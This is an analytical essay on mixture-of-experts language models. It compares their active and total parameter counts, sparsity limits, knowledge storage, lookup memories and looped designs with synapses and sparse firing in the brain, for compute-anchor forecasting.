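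Confusing a model's active fraction with its ratio of experts would matter for a parameter-count anchor. If Cotra's 3e14 is a count of active parameters, dividing it by K3's active fraction gives 8e15 stored parameters. Multiplying it by K3's ratio of total to active experts (896 to 16) would give 1.7e16, about twice as many.

### Active fractions from 2017 to 2026

Networks made of several experts are older than large language models. The *‘MoE NN’ directory*, a bibliography on gwern.net, includes a literature survey from 2012. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the layer described above. Google followed with GShard in 2020 and Switch Transformers, which had more than a trillion parameters, in 2021.

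These early models were already extremely sparse in the share of experts they used. The largest GShard model had 2,048 experts in each MoE layer and used two, and the largest Switch model used one of 2,048. The share of parameters they used is harder to state. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists GShard at over 600 billion parameters but notes that sources do not report its active count consistently.

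Later open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at first had far fewer experts. The table begins with Mixtral, which has 47 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active ones, according to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
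| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |

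The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and the two Kimi models come from their developers' reports. Those for the newer DeepSeek models come from Raschka's ranking in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*. Those for Mistral's model come from a news report on the model's preview, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Mistral planned to release the weights three weeks after the preview.

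Between late 2023 and mid-2025 the active fraction in this table fell by a factor of nine. Since then it has stayed between about 3% and 5%, even though the largest model has nearly tripled in size. The strongest closed models may differ, but their developers generally do not publish parameter counts.

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash also shows that the active count need not be a single number. It uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes but only 8 billion for each token of the prompt it reads, so its active fraction while reading is 1.4%. (The 552 billion in the table covers the main body of the model.)

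### What limits sparsity

If idle experts add almost no FLOP, a developer could keep adding them. Experiments by K2's developers suggest that the model would have kept improving. They trained a series of small models that all ran eight routed experts per token but stored different numbers of them. Models with an E/k of 48 reached the same loss with 1.69 times less compute than those at 8, 1.39 times less than those at 16, and 1.15 times less than those at 32. Each doubling of the stored experts saved a little under a fifth of the compute, with no sign of levelling off. The developers stopped at 48 because more experts would have made the infrastructure more complex.

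Sarkar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, tested the question more directly. They trained MoE models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total, and fitted a formula for the loss. With rounded coefficients, and with the active fraction a in place of their 1 − S, it reads

loss = 0.31 + 8.5 / N_tot^0.105 + 88 / D^0.207 + 0.18 / a^0.125 + 0.71 / (a^0.557 × N_tot^0.170 × G^0.951)

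*D* is the number of training tokens. *G* measures how finely the designers divided the experts. It is 1 if each expert is as wide as the dense block it replaces, and 4 if each is a quarter as wide. More stored parameters and more data lower the loss, while the two terms containing *a* raise it as the model becomes sparser.

They then fixed the FLOP budget, 6 × N_act × D, and looked for the active fraction with the lowest loss. At every budget, this was the smallest fraction tested, about 2%. A sparser model can store more parameters for the same FLOP, and in the tested range this gain always outweighed the penalty for sparsity. As the active fraction falls, the best total parameter count rises and the best active count falls.

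According to the formula, at a budget of 1e22 FLOP with G = 4, cutting the active fraction from 50% to 4% lowers the best achievable loss by about 0.096, roughly as much as using three and a half times the compute at 50%. A further cut to 1.9% lowers the loss by only 0.014. That is still equivalent to about 25% more compute, in line with the saving K2's developers found from doubling the number of experts.

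The same formula turns upward at an active fraction of about 0.7%, which is sparser than any model tested. This is weak evidence for a real optimum, because the data determine most of the coefficients only in combination. Sarkar and colleagues do not claim that the trend continues much beyond the range they tested.

A clear optimum appeared once they counted hardware time instead of FLOP. Developers rent or buy chips for a period, and a cluster never reaches its peak speed. Sarkar and colleagues therefore define the useful budget as

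deliverable FLOP = peak FLOP × utilisation × share of time spent training

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that goes into the model's necessary arithmetic. Sparser models have lower utilisation, for two main reasons.

Chips are efficient when they apply the same parameters to many tokens at once. Routing splits a batch among the experts, which makes each multiplication smaller and less efficient. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a dense block processes all of them, but each of K2's experts processes only about 85. According to Sarkar and colleagues, treating the experts' work as one large multiplication can overstate its efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

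The other is communication. The experts do not fit on one chip, so the cluster has to send each token's numbers to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. When the experts are on several machines, the slowest connection delays all the others.

On a simulated cluster of 512 chips, the sparsest configuration took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the densest. Dividing the experts more finely had a larger effect, up to 2.66 times. Slowdowns this large can cancel the modest gains from the final increases in sparsity.

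Sarkar and colleagues analysed a smaller case, in which 32 Nvidia B200 chips run for five days. With a budget of 3.3e21 FLOP, the best active fraction was 1.5%, the lowest allowed, but below 4% the cluster could not deliver that many FLOP in five days. When they let the number of training tokens depend on each design's actual speed, the best active fraction fell between the ends of the allowed range, and the predicted loss was 0.031 lower than at 1.5%. They also trained models with up to 250 billion total parameters and found that, as predicted, the ranking by loss reversed when they compared designs by hardware time instead of FLOP.

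Developers describe similar pressures. Kimi (2026) says that at K3's level of sparsity, routing becomes a central difficulty and uneven use of experts can slow training on large clusters. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that grew from 192 to 256 experts per layer while keeping 33 billion active parameters. Its developers used their available FLOP to set a target for total parameters, then settled on 256 experts because that number divides evenly among chips. Designs with a million tiny experts also exist, but *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* finds that the overhead of reading the weights, doing small multiplications and searching for the right experts keeps them out of industrial use.

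The best active fraction therefore depends on the cluster. Faster connections between chips, or chips that handle small multiplications better, would favour sparser models at the same FLOP budget. A forecast that applies an active fraction of 0.03 to a model with 1e14 or more parameters assumes that the hardware limits of 2025 and 2026 will still hold when somebody builds that model.

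## Are sparse firing and expert routing the same kind of sparsity?

A brain and an MoE model both have many connections but use only a small part of them at a time. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired AI, treats this as a real parallel and compares experts to brain regions that specialise in different kinds of information. If the parallel is close, a forecaster has some reason to match total parameters to synapses, because both counts include the same sort of idle capacity. Otherwise, an idle parameter and an idle synapse may be worth very different amounts.

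### The 3% coincidence

Kimi K2 uses 3.1% of its parameters for each token. This is close to one estimate for the brain, that 0.5% to 2.5% of synapses are active at any given time. Counting only its routed experts, K2 uses 2.1%, which is within that range.

But the brain's figure depends on the time window. The range of 0.5% to 2.5% is the share of synapses that carry a spike in 5 to 25 milliseconds, at an average of one spike per second. K2's figure covers the processing of a whole token, and a person who reads four words a second spends about 250 milliseconds on each. In that time, 22% of synapses carry a spike at 1 Hz, which is seven times K2's share. At Lennie's rate of 0.16 Hz, about 4% do, which is close to K2's share.

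MoE models have no characteristic active fraction either. The largest DeepSeekMoE model used about 15% of its parameters and Mixtral 28%, while DeepSeek V4.1-Flash uses 1.4% when it reads a prompt. Dense models, which use 100%, are still common. K2's developers stopped adding experts because more would have complicated their infrastructure, whereas the brain's limit comes from its energy supply. There is no obvious reason for those two constraints to produce the same fraction.

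It isn't clear that brains and language models should have the same active fraction. A large language model stores far more facts than any one person knows, and a single task needs only a few of them, so the best active fraction for a language model could be well below the brain's, perhaps under 0.5%.

It might be better to compare how quickly each system uses its parameters or synapses. If K2's router picked eight of 384 experts independently for every token, each layer would have used half its experts after 33 tokens and 88% after 100. At four tokens a second, reaching half would take about eight seconds. If synapses carry spikes at random, half of them will have carried one after 0.7 seconds at 1 Hz, or 4.3 seconds at 0.16 Hz. K2 would probably take longer in practice, because neighbouring tokens tend to share a topic and therefore some of their experts. Still, both systems would use most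 of their connections within minutes, so being idle at one moment does not make a connection redundant.

### One human brain or a hundred mice

MoE models were already an awkward case for the anchors in 2021. Karnofsky wrote that GPT-3 was the first language model to come reasonably close to the size of a mouse brain, which has about a trillion synapses. In a footnote, he excluded MoE models, which he thought "we should disregard for these purposes". The exclusion mattered because the largest Switch model had more than a trillion parameters, so by total parameter count, a model had already reached the size of a mouse brain.

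A reader asked Karnofsky for his reasons, pointing out that MoE designs seemed to allow models a thousand times larger for the same compute, and that the brain also uses different groups of neurons for different tasks. Karnofsky replied that an MoE model is essentially several distinct models plus a procedure for assigning problems to them. Training cost grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so a hundred models, each a hundredth as large, would together cost about a hundredth as much as one big model. He compared an MoE model to using 100 mouse brains in place of one human brain, which is about 100 times the size of a mouse brain. The mouse brains would be much cheaper to train but presumably less capable.

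Another commenter agreed that MoE models were weak but emphasized how their parts connect. The commenter wrote that the brain is sparse and partly modular, but that long-range connections let distant regions communicate, and regions can join or leave the work as signals circulate. In models like Switch, a token made a single pass and each expert worked in isolation. In the commenter's version of the analogy, one mouse is an overworked manager who emails each job to one or two of 99 employees. They have to finish it immediately, without asking questions or talking to each other. Letting them confer would give up the independence that let the design use little compute. Karnofsky thought this version was better than his own.

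The commenter also suspected that MoE research was a distraction from building larger dense models. Another participant argued that if MoE models were anywhere near a thousand times better, something dramatically better than GPT-3 would already have appeared. The thousandfold gain never came, but MoE research no longer looks like a distraction, since the leading open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral are now MoE models.

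Experts in a transformer are parts of a layer, not distinct models as Karnofsky described them, and this was already true in 2021. They train together and share the model's attention and everything else outside the expert blocks. One of K2's experts holds about 0.004% of the model's parameters and performs one step in processing a token, so it could do nothing useful alone. A mouse brain is the wrong comparison because it runs a whole animal.

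The complaint about isolation has become weaker. The largest Switch model routed each token to one of 2,048 experts in each MoE layer. K2 routes each token to eight of 384 and adds up their outputs, which allows about 1e16 combinations per layer. Experts in the same layer still cannot exchange information, but those in the next layer receive the combined result, along with information that attention brings in from earlier tokens.

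The commenter's point about recurrence has held up better. During a pass, signals move only forward. A model that writes out its reasoning has a kind of loop, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, and the router can then choose different experts. But this loop passes on a chosen token, along with any earlier results the attention layers can look up, whereas brain regions can send signals back to each other directly. The commenter was also right that communication between experts adds overhead, and moving tokens between chips is now one of the main limits on sparsity.

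### What gets selected, and how

| | Brain | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of selection | One neuron, with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 outgoing synapses | One expert, with 44 million parameters |
| What selects it | The sum of the neuron's own inputs | A router, which runs the eight highest-scoring experts in each layer |
| Recurrence | Signals loop between regions | Forward only within a pass; written tokens return as input |
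| Learning in inactive parts | Some synapses change without being used | A token does not train the experts it skips |
| What sparsity saves | Energy per spike | FLOP per token |

A K2 expert has roughly 4,400 to 44,000 times as many parameters as a neuron has outgoing synapses. Each expert contains 2,048 hidden units, which are intermediate values in a feed-forward block, and each hidden unit has about 21,500 parameters attached to it. By this measure, a hidden unit is much closer to a neuron than an expert is. The router switches on all 2,048 hidden units in an expert together, whether or not each one contributes anything.

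The two also differ in when selection happens. K2's router selects experts before any of them computes anything, using only 7,168 parameters per expert. A neuron fires or stays silent only after adding up its inputs, so the synapses that lead to a silent neuron may have carried signals and affected the outcome, while an expert that isn't selected does no computation. The router also selects 480 experts for every token, whether the token is a comma or part of the hardest step of a proof.

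During training, an expert gets no gradient from a token it did not process, because it had no effect on the output for that token. But training updates the parameters once per batch, and in a large batch almost every expert processes some tokens, so nearly every parameter changes at every update. Learning in the brain is more local and has no batches, though synapses can change while idle, for example when a neuron scales all its inputs up or down to keep its firing rate steady.

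Idle capacity uses resources in both the cortex and MoE models. In Lennie's energy budget for the cortex, molecular pumps use about three quarters of their energy to keep cells at their resting voltage. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb for writing text with a short context, an MoE model that uses an eighth of its parameters costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size. This is four times what its active parameters alone would suggest.

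### Silent units in dense models

A dense model uses every parameter on every token, but many of its hidden units may still contribute nothing to the output. In a simple feed-forward block, one matrix of parameters calculates a value for each hidden unit. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, before a second matrix turns the values into the output. In many transformers that use ReLU, most hidden units are zero for a typical token, and which units are zero varies from token to token. This resembles sparse firing more closely than expert routing does, because each unit's own inputs determine whether it is active, and no designer fixes how many units will be active.

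The two differ in how much computation they save. A standard chip multiplies by zero as it would by any other number, because picking out scattered entries to skip would slow it down. Even a chip that could skip them perfectly would have to do the first multiplication to find out which units are silent. If 5% of units are active, a block with two equal matrices would still need 52.5% of its FLOP, because it needs all of the first half and 5% of the second. In the gated design with three matrices, one matrix is enough to determine which units are silent, so the minimum is about 37%. Many newer models also replace ReLU with smoother functions that rarely give exactly zero, which leaves less to skip.

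MoE models avoid most of this overhead because the router predicts which groups of thousands of units will be useful. This prediction takes little compute but is coarse, so some of the units it switches on will be silent or nearly so. K2's 3.1% therefore includes everything the model computes, while the brain's 0.5% to 2.5% includes only connections that carry a signal. If models were measured the same way as the brain, K2's share would be lower than 3.1%, and a dense model's could be far below 100%.

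Dense models also divide their work among units in a way that resembles the brain. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Each hidden unit's score was the change in its value between the two problems multiplied by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that value. The researchers kept the top 0.1% of units.

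Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these units on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Han and colleagues ran the models with the selected units set to the values they take on the other version of the problem. This reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% elsewhere. Changing the language units had the most specific effect, reducing accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% outside language. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the units for language were separate from the rest, but the units for the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other.

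Han and colleagues chose the 0.1% cut-off, so it does not measure how much of a model a task needs, though the pattern held for cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%. Many of the tasks also lack brain recordings, and the researchers assigned them to brain networks based on each network's known functions. Even so, the result weakens one argument for treating MoE models as especially brain-like. Neuroscientists have suggested that the brain specialises to save energy, since using separate neurons for each kind of task lets the rest stay quiet. But these models specialised even though their training did not penalise active units. Han and colleagues suggest that separate groups of units prevent different computations from interfering with each other. If so, specialised parts can arise with or without sparsity, and finding them in an MoE model is little evidence that expert routing works like sparse firing.

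### Do experts behave like brain networks?

Experts do specialise, but usually not by subject, as their name might suggest. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes them as fine-grained task experts, each performing a narrow operation. Experts in early layers tend to join parts of words, those in middle layers to handle syntax, those in deeper layers to retrieve knowledge about a subject, and those in the last layers to enforce formatting. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that routing is highly polysemantic, meaning that a single expert serves many apparently unrelated features of the text. The two findings are compatible if an expert specialises in an operation that many subjects require, a possibility that *RouterInterp* raises but leaves for later work.

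Either way, one expert is a poor match for a brain region, but groups of experts look like a better one. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compared the experts that four models used more for languages other than English with those they used more for mathematics or medicine. Above a certain threshold of specialisation, the two sets did not overlap. The paper presents this as support for an earlier proposal that language and thought are functionally separate in language models. Han and colleagues found a similar separation in dense models, so routing may not be the cause.

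In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) asked what it takes for experts to form brain-like pathways. They built small networks with three layers, each with a large expert, a small expert and a connection that skipped the layer without any computation. They trained 20 copies on the same 82 simple cognitive tasks and found almost no consistency across copies in which tasks used the larger experts (average correlation 0.03).

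A penalty for using larger experts raised the correlation to 0.15. Relaxing that penalty on tasks that a network was still doing badly raised it further, to 0.71. But the networks still depended on experts outside the main pathway. In the unmodified version, blocking every expert that contributed less than 2.5% of a layer's output reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 16.4%. Randomly switching off such experts during training made the networks much more robust to their removal, but lowered accuracy before any were removed to about 86%.

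With all these changes, the networks used more computation on harder tasks. Disabling the largest expert in each layer worsened performance on difficult tasks but had little effect on easy ones. Patients show a similar pattern after damage to the multiple-demand system, a set of brain regions active in many kinds of difficult task. Hard tasks also moved to larger experts early in training and gradually back to smaller ones. Cook and colleagues compare this to how animals need the cortex to learn some skills that simpler brain regions can later carry out.

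The penalty represents the energy the brain uses, and large language models have nothing like it. K2's experts are all the same size, each token goes to the same number of them, and training pushes the router to use them equally. The experiment is therefore a reason to expect ordinary MoE models to lack this kind of pathway, though networks this small are weak evidence about trillion-parameter models. Cook and colleagues' design also has no loops back to earlier layers. They suggest that the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, might do the routing, but they did not test this.

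In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) built the correspondence in by dividing the layers of an existing language model into four experts and training each to match one brain network. They then applied the tests that neuroscientists use to locate these networks in people. They report that the language test picked out units in the language expert and the test for demanding reasoning mainly picked out the logic expert, but the test for social reasoning failed to find the social expert, probably because it used too few examples.

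*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) describes a system that groups its predictions by cortical network and came first among 27 entries in a contest to predict brain activity in people watching films. Here too, the designers supplied the brain's divisions. These systems show that an MoE model can have brain-like parts, but not that routing produces such parts without designers specifying them.

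### The price of sparsity

Sparsity may also affect how much each connection contributes. A network that activates few of its connections at a time uses less energy than a denser one, but it generally needs more connections to reach the same ability. The brain is under strong pressure to save energy, so on this argument it has many synapses that each contribute little. A very sparse network may also need to store some information more than once so that it is available in whichever part is active. One estimate is that the larger synapses store about 5 bits and a typical one less than 1.

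If that is right, a synapse adds less capacity than a parameter in a dense model, so a dense model with 1e14 parameters would have more capacity than a brain with 1e14 synapses. We can't tell from the argument how much more. If sparsity made a synapse add a tenth as much capacity as a dense parameter, a dense model with 1e13 parameters would match that brain.

Experiments with language models support the general direction. In Sarkar and colleagues' formula, loss rises as the active fraction falls, if total parameters and training data are held fixed. The Kempner Institute's *Mixture of Parrots* trained models to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50, and dense models did better than MoE models with the same total number of parameters.

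This gives some support to comparing synapses with the total parameters of an MoE model, since both counts should be discounted for sparsity, though not necessarily by the same amount. In Sarkar and colleagues' formula, one of the two penalties for sparsity shrinks almost in proportion as experts become narrower, so making them a quarter as wide makes it 3.7 times smaller. Neurons are much smaller units than experts, so at the same active fraction the brain may lose less of its capacity to sparsity than an MoE model does. The other penalty does not depend on the width of the experts, and it adds about 0.1 to the loss as the active fraction falls from 1 to 0.03. The formula describes only language models with up to 79 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether either relationship extends to neurons.

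## What do stored parameters and active parameters each add to a model's abilities?

Total and active parameters are equal in a dense model, so experiments on dense models cannot show what each contributes. MoE models separate the two counts, as do two newer designs. Lookup memories add many parameters but almost no computation, while looped models add computation without adding parameters. The evidence is clearest for factual knowledge, which depends mainly on total parameters. Reasoning depends on both counts, as well as on the training data and how long the model runs on each problem.

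### Knowledge in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can store by training them on facts about invented people. They randomly picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Specifying one of 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and a whole biography takes about 50 bits. Because the facts are random, a model cannot deduce one from another, so if it gets them right more often than chance, it must have stored some of them.

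Well-trained models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter, enough for a model with 100 million parameters to hold about 4 million biographies. To store that much, the models had to see each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was irrelevant descriptions of other random people, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored as little as a twentieth as much useful knowledge. The 2 bits are therefore closer to a ceiling than to what a model retains from ordinary web pages.

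Allen-Zhu and Li then replaced each feed-forward block with 32 experts, so that the model used only 8.8% of its parameters on each token. Capacity for a given total number of parameters fell by a factor of 1.3, to roughly 1.5 bits per total parameter. It would have fallen about elevenfold if it depended on active parameters. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell by a factor of 1.5.

A proof in the Kempner Institute's *Mixture of Parrots* supports this. It concerns a model with K experts that has to memorise n items. If the router spreads the items evenly, each expert learns only n/K of them. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the model stores about n + K parameters and uses n/K + K of them at a time. With a million items and 1,000 experts, it stores about a million parameters and uses 2,000. A dense model also needs about n parameters for this task, but it uses all of them every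 time.

Real facts are harder to count than invented ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on up to 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. Among MoE models whose size is public, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41%. These models also differ in their training data, and those with more total parameters tend to have more active ones, so the comparison separates the two effects less clearly than a controlled experiment would. The paper also cites a higher storage estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

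*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) suggests that stored capacity protects knowledge even when a model's parameters lose precision. Its evidence comes from two MoE models that kept much of their knowledge of word meanings after heavy compression, and two models are too few to rule out other explanations.

### Sparse patterns in associative memory

In models of memory in the brain, capacity also depends on the total number of connections. An associative memory is a network of neurons that stores patterns and can complete a pattern from part of it. Each pattern is a set of neurons that fire together, and f is the fraction of the network's neurons in that set. The network stores a pattern by strengthening the synapses between those neurons. All the patterns share the same synapses, so each new one adds noise to the recall of the others, and beyond a certain number recall fails.

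In a version of the theory by Treves and Rolls, that number is roughly

P ≈ 0.2 × C / (f × ln(1/f))

where C is the number of synapses each neuron receives from others in the network. The factor of 0.2 is approximate and depends on details of the network. Suppose C is 10,000. If a tenth of the neurons fire in each pattern, the network can store about 8,700 patterns. If a hundredth fire, it can store about 43,000. Sparser patterns interfere less because they overlap less: two random patterns share 10% of their active neurons in the first case and 1% in the second.

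But a sparser pattern contains less information. Specifying which neurons are active takes 0.47 bits per neuron when f is 0.1 and 0.08 bits when f is 0.01. Multiplying by the number of patterns and dividing by C gives about 0.41 bits per synapse in the first network and 0.35 in the second. Sparser activity therefore lets a network store many more memories, but each contains less information, so the total information per synapse changes little.

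Only 1% of the neurons in the sparser network fire during one recall, yet its capacity depends on all of its synapses. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's result for experts. The theory assumes random patterns and a simple learning rule, so its figure for bits per synapse is a rough guide at best. The finding that capacity is proportional to the number of synapses is more robust, because every synapse helps store some of the patterns.

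### Facts and reasoning at fixed compute

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison between storing facts and reasoning with them. The 16-layer MoE models in its main family all trained on the same 125 billion tokens of web pages, scientific text, mathematics and code. They differed in the width of their layers, the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number of experts each token used (2 to 16). Because the data was fixed, models with equal active parameters needed equal training compute.

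The memorisation tests were TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage and arguably tests common sense as much as memory. The reasoning tests were GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a variant of it.

Adding experts without changing how many each token used steadily lowered the training loss. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the loss fell. Scores on GSM8K improved at first but could then drop, even while the loss kept falling. They peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens.

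Active compute mattered mainly for reasoning. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at maths, while scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag hardly depended on sparsity. However, sparser models did better on all the tasks when the active count was small, and denser ones moved ahead in maths only at larger active counts. A second family of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed the same pattern on programming tests.

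Some of the decline in maths may come from too little data per expert. If each token uses two experts, each expert trains on an average of 31 billion tokens when there are eight experts, but only about 1 billion when there are 256. Nakamura and colleagues note that larger training sets could shift the best design towards sparser models. Kimi K2 trained on about 15 tokens per total parameter, not far below the best ratio in Nakamura's experiments. If the same ratio is best for much larger models, K2's low active fraction may have reduced its reasoning ability only slightly.

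Maths scores also fell when there were many more than 20 tokens per total parameter, probably because those models had too few parameters. Extra data did no harm in itself. Training one model on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion raised its GSM8K score from 31.8% to 36.3% and its TriviaQA score from 27.9% to 53.5%. The researchers say the gain in maths was small because the extra text was mostly general web pages.

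A difference between models at equal training loss also does not by itself show that active compute is the cause. Models of the same design can reach the same loss but perform differently in maths if they were trained with different learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training update). The case for active compute is stronger because the pattern appeared across several widths, numbers of experts and tasks.

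Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in reading in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, which mainly studied the best size and sparsity for a given training budget. They compared models that left between 0% and 98% of their experts idle. For language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, a model's training loss predicted its score regardless of sparsity. In reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage the model is given, sparser models did slightly worse than denser ones with the same loss. They suggest the sparser models did too little computation per token, but say this needs further analysis.

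### Lookup memories

A lookup memory is a large table from which a model reads a few rows for each token. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Engram. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers, so the same short phrase always leads to the same rows. The model then adds the contents of those rows to its representation of the text, in proportion to how well they fit the context. Enlarging the table adds parameters but no FLOP per token.

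The table gives the scores, in per cent, of four models trained on the same 262 billion tokens, each with 3.8 billion active parameters. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and RACE-High is a reading test based on school exams.

| | Dense | MoE | MoE with Engram | MoE with larger Engram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
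| Parameters in the lookup table | none | none | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| GSM8K | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| BBH | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| RACE-High | 66.0 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 79.2 |

Adding total parameters can improve a model's reasoning as well as its knowledge of facts. The dense model and the plain MoE model do about the same amount of computation per token, yet the extra experts raised the maths score by 23 points and the trivia score by only 16. Experts can store learned procedures as well as facts, and the router can select the experts that suit a problem. The MoE model trained on about 10 tokens per total parameter, half the best ratio Nakamura and colleagues found. A smaller MoE model might have done better at maths, but this one was still far ahead of the dense model.

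The lookup table improved reasoning too. The smaller Engram model has as many total parameters as the plain MoE model but fewer experts, and it gained more on BBH than on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues think the table spares the early layers from piecing together names and stock phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. As evidence, they found that representations in the Engram model's fifth layer were most similar to those in about the twelfth layer of the plain MoE model.

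The model's factual recall depended heavily on the table. When the researchers switched the table off after training, scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. This probably overstates how much a model needs such a table, because a model trained without one would have stored more of those facts elsewhere.

A table also can't replace experts altogether. In smaller models with fixed total and active parameters, the loss was lowest when the table held 20–25% of the inactive parameters, and it rose as the table's share grew beyond that. So even parameters that add no FLOP contribute differently depending on where they are in the model.

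### Looped models

A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. With r loops, each parameter in those layers accounts for about 2 × r FLOP per token instead of 2, so the number of active parameters no longer determines the compute.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained looped models called Ouro with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. With four loops, these matched ordinary models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. But they also used about as much compute per token as dense models with 5.6 billion and 10.4 billion parameters, so looping saved memory but not compute.

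Zhu and colleagues repeated the biography test on small models to find out where the improvement came from. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so running the layers four times did not increase the number of facts a model could store.

Looping did help models combine what they had learned. In one test, a model had to work out nested sums without writing down any steps, using modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On the hardest version, with 24 operations, a three-layer model was right 11.0% of the time. Running the same three layers four times raised this to 92.2%. A model with 12 separate layers, which used as much computation as the looped model and had about four times as many parameters in its layers, was right only 34.8% of the time.

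*CHASE* (2026) reports similar results on this task for Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text instead of comparing tokens through attention. Models with fewer layers and more loops did better at equal compute. This kind of arithmetic involves applying the same few rules repeatedly, so it suits looping unusually well.

For general text prediction, looping is less efficient. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) fits a scaling law in which a looped model has the effective size

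N_once + r^φ × N_rec

Here N_rec is the number of parameters inside the loop, N_once is the number outside it, and φ measures how much repetition is worth. Running a block twice would be as good as having two separate blocks if φ were 1, and would add nothing if φ were 0. According to the fitted law, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. These figures imply that φ is about 0.45, so four runs of a block are worth about 1.9 separate blocks.

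More loops may not help indefinitely. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effective number of parameters approaches a limit as the number of loops grows, whereas in earlier formulas it grew without bound. The experiments used at most 16 loops, so the limit is an extrapolation.

### Storage and computation in a synapse

A synapse both stores learned information and takes part in computation, and each role suggests a different way of matching synapses to parameters.

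A synapse stores information whether or not it is in use, and so do the parameters of an idle expert. If a transformative model must hold as much learned information as a brain, a forecaster has reason to match total parameters to synapses, adjusted for how many bits each parameter and each synapse stores. At 0.35 bits per synapse and 1.5 bits per MoE parameter, one parameter would replace about four synapses. This adjustment is very uncertain, since the larger synapses may store about 5 bits each.

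The number of spikes that reach synapses each second is the relevant measure of the brain's computation, as in Carlsmith's estimate. This supports comparing how often brains and models use their connections. It gives less support to equating the number of active parameters with the number of synapses, because that would treat every synapse as if it took part in every step.

The storage comparison may also hold up better as AI methods improve. Li found that newer open-weight models recalled no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, while one estimate based on general benchmarks has capability per parameter doubling every three and a half months. Better training can teach a smaller model to reason well, but the model cannot work out an arbitrary date from other knowledge. However, a model that can search documents does not need to store every fact, so a transformative model might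 manage with less stored knowledge than a brain.

Written reasoning further weakens the link between active parameters and ability. A model that writes T tokens performs about 2 × N_act × T FLOP, excluding the comparisons between tokens. If Kimi K2 writes 10,000 tokens while solving a problem, it performs about 6.5e14 FLOP. A dense model with 3.3e14 parameters, close to Cotra's median, would perform about as many in a single forward pass. The two models might still differ in ability, because some problems need more stored knowledge or more computation within a single step. But K2 can apply far more computation to one problem than its active count of 32.6 billion suggests.

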